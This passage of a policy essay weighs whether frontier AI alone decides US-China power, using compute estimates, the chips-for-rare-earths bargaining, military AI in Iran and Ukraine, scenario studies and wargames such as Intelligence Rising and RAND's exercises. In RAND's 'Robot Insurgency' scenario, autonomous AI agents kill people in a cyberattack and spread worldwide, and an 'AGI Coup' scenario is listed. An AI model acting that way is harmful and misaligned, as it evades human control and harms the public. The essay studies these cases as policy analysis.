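| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Chinese models, general ability | About 6.5 |
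| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models, general ability | Up to 9 |

The gap seems to have narrowed between 2025 and the summer of 2026 and has probably widened since, with no clear trend over the two years as a whole. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the newest Chinese model significantly below the American frontier at hacking. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November the best American model scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model scored 47. But the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and the nine-month figure assumes that new American restrictions will work.

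All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time China will need to reach today's American level. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, and Chinese progress has not, China would need 16 months to make the progress that American models made in the last eight.

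### Counting chips from their memory and from space

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The estimate starts from the supply of the scarcest component, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory, plus what it smuggled in 2025, is enough for about 430,000 chips. Chinese factories can supply memory for another 240,000, and newly smuggled memory is enough for 80,000. The remaining 750,000 chips use a slower memory that is easier to get.

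The average Nvidia chip is also more than six times as fast as the average Huawei chip. Huawei makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen, with this share falling to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes Huawei's chairman admitting that the company cannot meet demand even in China.

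Satellite images provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises Ben Cottier's November 2026 report, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI reached that figure. The researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment, then calculated how much heat it could remove and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. They inferred the kinds of chip from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before customers install them. They estimated that there were about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. From the cooling equipment, they estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts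 once a fourth building opens, between the ratings of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and the electrical substation (304 megawatts).

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to judge whether a building is running, based on water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and the coloured smears left by spinning fans. The weakest step is identifying the chips, because the images cannot show which ones are inside.

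The Horinger site reached its present size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre was already that big in August 2024, so China is about two years behind on this measure. Electricity is not the obstacle. Matching Colossus 2 using the chips installed at Horinger would take about 2.4 gigawatts, and Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

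National totals are less certain. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those records don't show who rents the chips. The Institute for Progress, which also counts smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

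ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the number of chips in two ways. One analyst added up the supply and got 2.7 million. Another started from the work that Chinese AI has to do and got 2.8 million without having seen the first result. The second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second analyst considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and the estimate would be 5.6 million chips at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

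### Why so much compute buys so few months

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI training compute as China. According to Heffernan's account of the study, that advantage alone would imply a 13-month lead, but Chinese laboratories make up about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the American lead, it adds about three months before copying and less than two months after. On this rough model, doubling the advantage again would barely change the lead.

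How much of China's progress comes from copying American models is disputed, and several of those who say that much of it does have an interest in saying so. Anthropic, which sells models that Chinese laboratories copy, says those laboratories are close to American ones because of distillation and loopholes in export controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In testimony to Congress in April, Kyle Chan called the copying serious but argued that it can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain how good Chinese models are. China has rejected the accusations.

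Comparing only the best models understates the American lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year and argued that total compute was the more important advantage. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is stronger. The United States could therefore get much more work out of AI than China does, provided its firms and government agencies find enough for the copies to do.

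### Chips against magnets

In April 2025 Donald Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Within days, China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Rare earths are metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. As Johannes Späth notes in *The Great AI Game* (2026), China has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine them, so even ore mined elsewhere mostly passes through Chinese plants. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries ran out of magnets and had to stop production lines.

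That same month, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls. The government reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over magnets.

The two governments repeated the exchange in the autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced much broader controls, which even covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, where the two sides agreed to suspend their newest export controls for a year and the United States reduced its tariffs.

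In December Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. According to a CFR analysis, three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. They would also add about two-thirds to China's total compute as estimated by the Institute for Progress (IFP). In a separate report, IFP warned that if supply was tight, making H200s would use memory and packaging capacity that Nvidia needed for better chips for American customers.

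By May 2026 Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to China, according to a Tom's Hardware article republished by SoylentNews. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. China's government was apparently willing to give up a great deal of compute to make its industry independent. It would probably have taken the chips if it had expected access to the best AI to decide everything within a few years.

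AI mattered in this bargaining mainly because it made chips valuable. Chinese companies badly wanted chips to train and run models, so the American government could demand something in return for them. That leverage came from control of hardware, and having better models than China did not visibly help. Models could not replace the missing magnets, and nobody could build a refinery in the few weeks before the factories ran out.

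China's limits on magnet exports also did damage faster than American limits on chip exports. A car factory without magnets stops almost at once, whereas a laboratory that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind gradually. If AI progress became much faster, a few months without new chips would do far more damage, and leverage could shift towards the United States.

Tariffs that threatened Chinese exporters and Nvidia's wish to win back its Chinese customers also affected the outcome, so rare earths do not explain every American concession. Washington still restricted China's access to chips, and in late 2026 it tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware cites reports that those data centres now have spare capacity and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed its models.

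The American government can keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China only because ASML needs American components and the Netherlands needs American protection. Späth points out that China's control of rare earths does not depend on allies in this way. That control will last only until other countries build enough refineries of their own, which several are trying to do.

### Targets in Iran and drones in Ukraine

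When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, military planners used the Maven Smart System, which combines Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's data software. Späth, drawing on press reports, writes that Maven helped them select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, double the number of strikes that opened the Iraq war in 2003. In tests, a team of 20 people using Maven had matched the speed of a 2,000-person team from the Iraq war.

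AI therefore saved a great deal of staff work. It had less effect on the bombing, since the Americans had managed half as many opening strikes in 2003 without it. They also needed aircraft, bases, bombs and control of the air, which a language model did not supply. Over 38 days American forces struck 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If planners could choose 1,000 targets a day, something other than target selection must have limited the later pace, perhaps the supply of bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

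The campaign hardly drew on the American lead in compute. Military use of the system peaked at about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, roughly as much as 80,000 heavy civilian users consume. China has enough chips to run many similar systems. The American advantage came from connecting an AI model to years of intelligence data and to an air force that could act on the results.

Iran's most useful counter was its position on the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there probably would not derail the construction of AI data centres, but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf. Iran could therefore threaten the AI industry of the country bombing it, despite having no frontier AI of its own.

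The number of targets also measures how much an army attacked, not what it achieved. According to Späth, Israel's AI increased the supply of new targets in Gaza from about 50 a year to 100 a day. This 700-fold increase did not make Israel 700 times as powerful, and it left people much less time to check whether each target was the right one.

Ukraine is a better test because its enemy is larger and has nuclear weapons. Ukrainian software searches satellite images for Russian positions, and some drones can lock onto a target by themselves, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In January 2026 Ukrainian forces used a ground robot to take three Russian soldiers prisoner. In April they captured a position using only unmanned machines, which Späth calls a first in military history.

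Russia has no AI company close to the frontier, yet four years after its invasion it still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine. It has more than three times Ukraine's population and a large arms industry, and its nuclear weapons have discouraged Western countries from sending troops. Ukraine could not have fought for so long without Western money and ammunition. AI helped Ukraine use drones well despite jamming, which matters a lot at the front, but this AI is mostly small programs that run on the drone itself. A Russian engineer who recovers a drone can study its program. Neither side's results depend much on who has the best frontier model.

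Späth goes further, concluding that compute and data are replacing population and military size as the foundations of power. The two wars support a more modest conclusion, that AI made existing forces faster and cheaper to direct and that the side with more forces benefited more.

### Who gets the best models

The strongest American models became scarce for a while in June 2026, when the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described officials arguing over how to release Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, without endangering national security. Meanwhile, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would greatly accelerate cyber threats within months.

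Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about as good at long tasks as Anthropic's slightly older Opus 4.8. Customers who had lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 instead. By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

The episode shows that refusing to supply a model may give little leverage when a good substitute exists. Suppose the best American model saves a ministry $10 million a year and a free Chinese model saves it $8 million. If the American model were withdrawn, the ministry would lose only $2 million a year, plus the cost of switching. The threat of withdrawal becomes more serious as the gap between the models grows or as the ministry builds more of its work around one company's product.

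Cybersecurity could be an exception, because a defender who is four months behind the attackers may already have lost. If only the newest American model can find a flaw in a country's power grid, the country needs that model or help from someone who has it. Chinese models are weak at hacking, so Washington has more leverage in cybersecurity than in office work. Britain is comparatively well placed, because its AI Security Institute can compare closed American models with open ones and works with CAISI.

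American laboratories do not sell their best models in China, and the US government restricts chip exports there as well. But Chan describes how Chinese developers send requests through networks of accounts that hide where they come from, then train their own models on the answers. It is much harder to deny China access to a model that millions of other people can use than to block the export of a machine the size of a bus.

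The United States has so far pressed its allies most clearly over chipmaking machines like ASML's. In May 2026 American lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow U.S. controls on chipmaking. Foreign governments worry that the same could happen with models. Segal adds that AI companies themselves could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or online content moderation.

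China has tried to gain influence by giving away access to its AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, largely because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The Decoder reported that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on one of them. The committee regards China's release of these models as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on them, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) connects China's open models with its industrial strength.

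The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because Beijing cannot switch off a model once a company has downloaded it. That gives China little immediate leverage. It would gain more if foreign companies came to depend on updates and Chinese developers then started charging for them or keeping them closed, and the committee says they have begun charging. China, though behind in AI, has still found a way to get its models into the American economy.

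### Späth's two contests

Späth argues that the United States and China are in a winner-takes-all contest for global hegemony, while every other country needs only AI that is good enough for its purposes. He thinks people are wrong to imagine all countries in a single race.

Those countries cannot build and run AI without foreign help, because that would require chips, chipmaking machines, refined minerals, data centres and models, and one or two suppliers dominate several of these. Späth cites an estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips. Japan has committed more than $16 billion of public money to a domestic rival, Rapidus, but chips are only one of the things it would need. Späth therefore advises governments to choose whom they depend on and bargain over the terms, which he calls managed dependency. They should also decide what they want AI for before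 spending money, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

His optimism about these countries depends on open models continuing to catch up with the frontier, which he calls the rubber-band dynamic. While it lasts, middle powers can avoid the Vassal's Wager that Amadori and colleagues describe.

But China makes the best open models, so a contestant in the first game is supplying the players in the second. If Chinese developers fall behind or stop publishing their models, the band will no longer hold for everyone who relies on them. China's catching up also makes the contest between the superpowers look less like winner-takes-all. If China always stays a few months behind, the United States wins only if getting there first brings an advantage that China can no longer take away. Späth says the future of the dynamic is uncertain, but he offers little evidence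 that such an advantage exists.

Chatham House, another think tank, distinguishes three races: to build the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. It expects China and smaller countries to do better in the last two, especially if investors lose patience with the cost of frontier models. This differs from Späth's account because China and the United States would compete in all three races, and a country could lose the first and still do well.

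### Whether this AI is strong enough to test the claim

The events of 2025 and 2026 do not contradict Amadori and colleagues' claim, which is about AI that does its own research. People still directed that research in both years, and the American lead was short. Judging the power of superhuman AI by Maven or GLM-5.2 may be like judging the power of nuclear weapons by the state of the bomb project in 1943.

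China, Iran and Russia have used leverage that better AI would not quickly remove. China can withhold rare-earth magnets because it has the refineries. Iran borders the Strait of Hormuz, and Russia has nuclear weapons. A much better AI might design a motor that needs no rare earths, but someone would still have to build factories to make it. China is also strong in industrial uses of AI. According to The Next Web, it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

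Both readings are plausible. The United States had the best models and 16 times the training compute and still had to bargain with China for magnets, which is strong evidence against the claim that the best AI already decides great-power competition. It is much weaker evidence about a future in which the lead is five years instead of seven months.

The next two years may show more clearly which reading is right, because Epoch AI expects the hardware gap to keep growing. If Chinese models fell years behind and Beijing then began to concede on issues unrelated to AI, such as its claims in the South China Sea, the single-factor model would look much stronger. If the hardware gap grew fourfold and the two governments still bargained as equals, that would suggest that other sources of leverage matter more. A weaker Chinese hold on rare earths would not by itself show which reading is right, because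 new refineries in Australia could cause it without any help from AI.

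## What scenario studies and games assume and find

Nobody can yet observe a great power with superhuman AI, so analysts write scenarios or run games in which people play governments and companies. Even writers who expect AI to transform the world use other variables besides how good the best AI becomes, which would be enough on its own if one factor decided everything. They choose these variables largely by judgement because, as CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes, the effect of AGI on US-China competition has received comparatively little rigorous attention.

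### Nine switches and 512 futures

*The future of AI*, a 2025 study by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether automated research drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous AI or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete. In "Plateau", AI settles into useful but narrow applications. In "Big AI", a few companies control capable agents that still need human oversight. The other three are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off".

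A longer list lies behind the two variables. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each either true or false. They include automated AI research, a reliable method of aligning AI with its developers' goals, powerful open-weight models, a front-runner at least a year ahead, and a binding international agreement. Nine such parameters have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, compared with two for a single parameter. The team discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

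The team kept nine parameters and removed three because it saw them as consequences of the others. One was a decisive strategic advantage, which it defined as AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence. The team thought superintelligence would probably lead to one, a question on which Fearon and Pimpale disagree with each other. Another was rapid adoption, which the team attributed mainly to AI's capabilities and the competition between developers, although Ding thinks adoption decides which country comes out ahead. The scenarios therefore can't serve as evidence that AI capability matters more than adoption or nuclear weapons, because the team assumed much of this at the start.

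Another rule excluded any arms race without automated AI research, because the team reasoned that governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. That rule alone eliminates 128 of the 512 settings. The team also excluded worlds with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China is less than a year, reasoning that both could not be true at once. But both would be true if the leading developer were Chinese, since America would then have no lead. Taken literally, the rule excludes this case, which is one of the outcomes that worries Washington most.

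A scenario can end in more than one way even when its parameters are fixed. The team first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts argued that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a lasting standoff, so "Arms Race" now has both endings. In "Plateau", the outcome depends on whether one enormous training run in 2027 succeeds. If it fails, investment collapses and people get used to cheap, modest AI. If it succeeds, a rival soon publishes a similar model, someone disables its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

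Amadori and colleagues gave every scenario exactly two possible endings, so their study cannot show whether fast scenarios have fewer than slow ones. They also declined to assign likelihoods.

### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) classifies scenarios by whether a single actor or several develop AGI and by who gains power as a result.

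| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call the centralisation of AGI development a crucial determinant of the outcome. Their table can't show this, because it pairs every outcome with both centralised and decentralised development. A forecaster who learned that several actors would develop AGI still couldn't use the table to rule out any outcome.

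The assumptions in each scenario explain its outcome. The coalition of democracies succeeds because the United States keeps its lead, its allies help to deny chips to adversaries, and AI helps defenders as much as attackers. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and easy to copy, so governments lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals. In "The Corked Bottle", an accident is serious enough to produce an early treaty, which the United States and China then both evade. These assumptions concern diplomacy as well as technology. According to the study, it is also unclear whether leading in AI gives a geopolitical advantage at all, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

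RAND chose the scenarios for their impact instead of their probability, and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. It assumes that AGI is possible and transformative. It defends this approach by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. His warning is a good reason for a government to read about strange futures, but it doesn't help the government decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

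*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, raises three questions: whether AI progress accelerates, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is really racing. The last is about the Chinese government's intentions, so even perfect knowledge of the technology would not answer it.

### Which variables recur

| Study | What varies | What it assumes or treats as a consequence |
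|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine parameters, summarised as speed and concentration | Adoption, job losses and the power to undermine nuclear deterrence follow from other factors |
| Pavel and colleagues | Number of leading developers, who gains | AGI is possible and transformative |
| *Foreign Affairs* essay | Acceleration, ease of copying, China's intentions | |

All three studies address, in some form, whether the best AI will stay in few hands. A similar factor, whether copying outpaces the leader's own progress, decides most runs of RAND's economic model. All three studies also allow for political choices, such as a treaty, an arms race or a decision not to race. Only the speed of progress concerns AI capability itself, and RAND's scenarios hold even that largely fixed.

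The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers talk to each other. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson, and Jeff Alstott of RAND. Pavel and colleagues cite Kokotajlo's work and thank Alstott for his support. If they share a blind spot, it could appear in every set of scenarios.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

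A scenario writer decides what everybody does, while in a game other people make some of those decisions and may surprise the designer. The best-documented AI game is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

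Most games had eight to 12 players, though some at conferences had as many as 60. Players form teams representing the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn covers about two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the other teams' choices, and may keep some of their own secret afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

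The game's rules make AI central. Research moves through four levels of technology, the last of which leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams also have military power, cyber power and "soft power" (influence through persuasion and prestige). The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. They later found this pace surprisingly accurate.

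Although every game used this technology tree, the endings varied widely. Often, several teams reached transformative AI on the final turn, an outcome the authors call "winners take all". In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader. A few games included nuclear war. Occasionally one side won through cyber power before anyone built transformative AI, and in a handful of games the players cooperated well enough to make the facilitators optimistic. Amadori and colleagues' three outcomes would not cover all of these endings.

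Having the best AI was also a poor predictor of who would win. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal its rival's work. This counts against the idea that a leader's advantage reinforces itself. However, the rules treat cyber power as a separate resource. If better AI automatically improved cyber defences, such theft would be rarer.

Control of chips mattered in most games. In about a third of the more recent ones, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The invasions set Western companies back considerably, but such disruptions usually slowed AI progress without stopping it.

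In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of delaying it because of the risk, but no team ever did. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, and at least one team in nearly every game had campaigned for AI safety. Some groups did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had such a system, and this often led to better endings.

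The players' own opinions are unlikely to explain this result, since people worried about AI would probably be unusually cautious. But no real people are harmed if a fictional AI goes wrong, and after hours of play, the players probably want to see the finale. They also know the game is about to end, so they have little reason to protect their reputation for the next round.

### RAND's crisis games

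RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are much shorter and more tightly scripted. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, playing the most senior members of the US National Security Council or advisers on a particular problem. They respond to a crisis in two turns and recommend a policy to the president. Girven, who writes for the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reported hundreds of simulations.

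In "Two Moonshots", a game RAND ran six times for its report, China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues found that, given the same facts about AI, participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Although the game presupposes AGI, participants were unsure whether it would give a lasting first-mover advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

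"Robot Insurgency" begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. RAND reports on four runs with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants did not know in the first turn who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for a confrontation near Taiwan. If it was an AI acting on its own, they wanted to work with China to shut down networks, and the government could not do both. The AI was equally powerful in either case, so a forecaster who knew only its capabilities could not have said whether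 the two countries would end up as enemies or partners.

RAND's report *Viral Uplift* covers ten other exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI.

These games hardly let the endings vary. RAND writes the second turn in advance, and the AI agents in "Robot Insurgency" spread whatever the participants recommend in the first turn. The runs differ in the advice participants give. In the "Robot Insurgency" runs, everyone advised the American president and nobody played China, so the games show how Americans might respond to a Chinese decision but not how Beijing would make one. RAND also sets the crises only 12 to 18 months ahead and tells participants to assume that world politics has changed little. This removes most of the long-term changes in power that the single-factor model is about, though it makes sense for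 emergency planning, and Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

### When rules return as findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies in their game usually develop AI faster than governments can regulate it. They say they designed the game to produce this outcome unless governments acted early. Players could have prevented it, so the result is some evidence of how rarely they tried, but it is not independent evidence that real companies will outpace real governments.

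Dice can have the same effect. If several teams deploy transformative AI, the facilitator rolls separately for the safety of each system, and the story ends badly if any of them is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one developer, 64% with two, and 51% with three. A player would conclude that competition is dangerous, but that result depends on treating the systems as independent. If the developers used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together, and each extra developer would add less risk.

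The choice of players is another assumption. Early on, the designers tried including teams that had neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it. These teams had little to do and seldom affected the outcome, so the standard game focuses on two governments and a few companies. This may be the right judgement about middle powers, and it agrees with Amadori and colleagues. But a facilitator who already thinks AI decides everything will probably let the Netherlands achieve less by withholding chipmaking machines than one who doesn't.

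More games would not remove these biases. If a rule makes war too likely, running the game 4,000 times instead of 43 would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely. The 43 games also do not provide proper frequencies, because the facilitators filled in reports on only 17 of them and relied heavily on memory for the others. They therefore mostly write "often" or "in quite a few games". The three facilitators also helped to design the game and wrote the analysis.

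Their players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America. All five conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI risk is common. Players portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. This portrayal could be accurate, or it could reflect how people in Britain and America imagine a government they know less well than their own.

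### What players add

A formal model leaves out any reaction its author did not think of. Players of Intelligence Rising stole research, bribed employees, nationalised companies and signed treaties they were secretly breaking. Those playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at one table and planned together throughout the game, without being told to. A model with one equation for each country would not capture the difference between that partnership and the constant bargaining between the US government and its companies.

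Games are good at showing which decisions a model needs to include, and they can expose plans that work only if everyone cooperates. In the few games with an agreement to slow AI development or share it, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity cheated. This can happen even if most players are honest. If four parties each had an independent 30% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat 76% of the time. A treaty that fails when anyone breaks it needs far more reliable members than that, which is why the authors emphasize verification so heavily.

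The facilitators themselves came to believe that an agreement protecting the loser's autonomy was critical, because a country that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western countries kept their independence. But they point out that nobody knows how to stop a winner from breaking such an agreement.

Deliberately varying a game's rules would help separate the players' reasoning from the designers' assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of policy game that does this by comparing decisions under different conditions, but they kept the core rules of Intelligence Rising nearly constant across the games they analysed. A useful experiment would randomly assign similar groups to two versions, one in which stealing AI lets the side that is behind catch up at once and another in which stolen AI is worth little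 without the right chips. If that side attacked equally often in both versions, its decision to attack would depend less on how easily AI can be copied than most scenario writers assume.

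## Whether a dominant factor makes the future easier to forecast

Scenarios and games explore possible futures, but a forecaster has to judge which are likely. Even if Amadori and colleagues are right that access to the best AI outweighs everything else, the forecaster still needs to know who will lead in AI and by how much, how a lead of that size affects world politics, and when those effects will occur. The single-factor argument gives only a rough account of the effects and doesn't address the other questions.

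The size of the lead is hard to predict even a year or two ahead. In April 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel expected an openly available model to match Anthropic's Mythos around 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Secrecy would have protected the American lead for a few weeks if the match came at the early end of that range, and for two years if it came at the late end.

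It is also unclear how a lead of a given size would affect the outcome. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow its own AI development. Nobody had a clear answer. They agreed that a bigger lead was better, but a forecaster can't predict from that what would happen with a lead of six months or 18 months.

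### A 22% lead, ten years later

A small calculation shows how much the missing knowledge can matter. Suppose one country's technology is 22% better than its rival's, which is a gap of 0.2 in logarithms. Suppose also that nothing else affects the gap, which changes each year in proportion to its own size, at a rate g. After t years the gap is

0.2 × e^(gt)

and the leader's advantage after ten years depends entirely on g:

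| g, per year | Leader's level after ten years, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 55 |

All these rates lie within the range Sytsma used for technology feedback, and the sign of that feedback determines whether a lead can fade. A forecaster who knows that g decides everything, but only that it is somewhere in this table, can't say whether the leader will be 8% ahead or 55 times as advanced. An error in measuring today's lead also grows. If the lead is really 10%, a rate of 0.3 makes the leader about 7 times as advanced instead of 55 times.

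Now suppose ten unrelated factors each typically raise or lower the ratio by about 10% over the decade. Their effects partly cancel out. If the leader again starts 22% ahead, it has a 90% chance of ending up between 0.7 and 2.1 times the follower's level. A forecaster who understands none of these ten factors can therefore give a far narrower range than one who has correctly identified the dominant factor in a world where only one matters.

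The outcome can also be predictable even when its date is not. Suppose that a 100-fold lead amounts to dominance and that g is certain to be between 0.2 and 0.5. The leader then reaches dominance after six years at the fastest rate and 16 at the slowest. Similarly, if every plausible rate is negative, the lead eventually fades, but the date is uncertain.

A dominant factor makes the end state easy to forecast when all its plausible values lead to the same outcome. At present they don't, because nobody has established whether AI speeds up research enough to keep the leader ahead of rivals who copy its work. Even if someone did, timing would still matter a great deal, because ten extra years might let a rival hide its missiles, build its own chip industry or negotiate a treaty, any of which could change the outcome.

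### What research on forecasting has found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well people with one big idea predict politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Experts typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock called experts who explained most things by a single idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes' probabilities were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality.

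The hedgehogs' poor record is weaker evidence against a single-factor model than it seems, because in every field Tetlock's experts failed to clearly beat even simpler rules that extrapolated from the past. A rule that next year will resemble this year uses only one fact, but it never predicts dramatic change. The hedgehogs' problem was therefore overconfidence more than simplicity.

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) gives stronger support to simple methods. It reviews 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods, and no paper's evidence favoured complexity on balance. It reports that complexity increased forecast errors by 27% on average. However, it defines a method as simple if the people who rely on it can easily understand it. The average of six easy forecasts could meet that definition, so the review does not support looking at only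 one cause. Complex methods have also done better since then. In the M4 competition of 2018, which tested methods on 100,000 series of business and economic data, the winner combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' simple benchmark.

Basing each prediction on a single clue can be more accurate than weighing all of them. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared multiple regression, which weighs all the available clues, with a rule called "take the best". To guess which of two cities is larger, for instance, the rule checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city has a top-division football team. If only one of them does, it picks that city. Otherwise it moves on to the next clue. Across 20 data sets, regression was right more often on the cases used to fit it, by 77%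 to 75%. The simple rule was right more often on new cases, by 71% to 68%, because regression had partly fitted accidents in the first sample.

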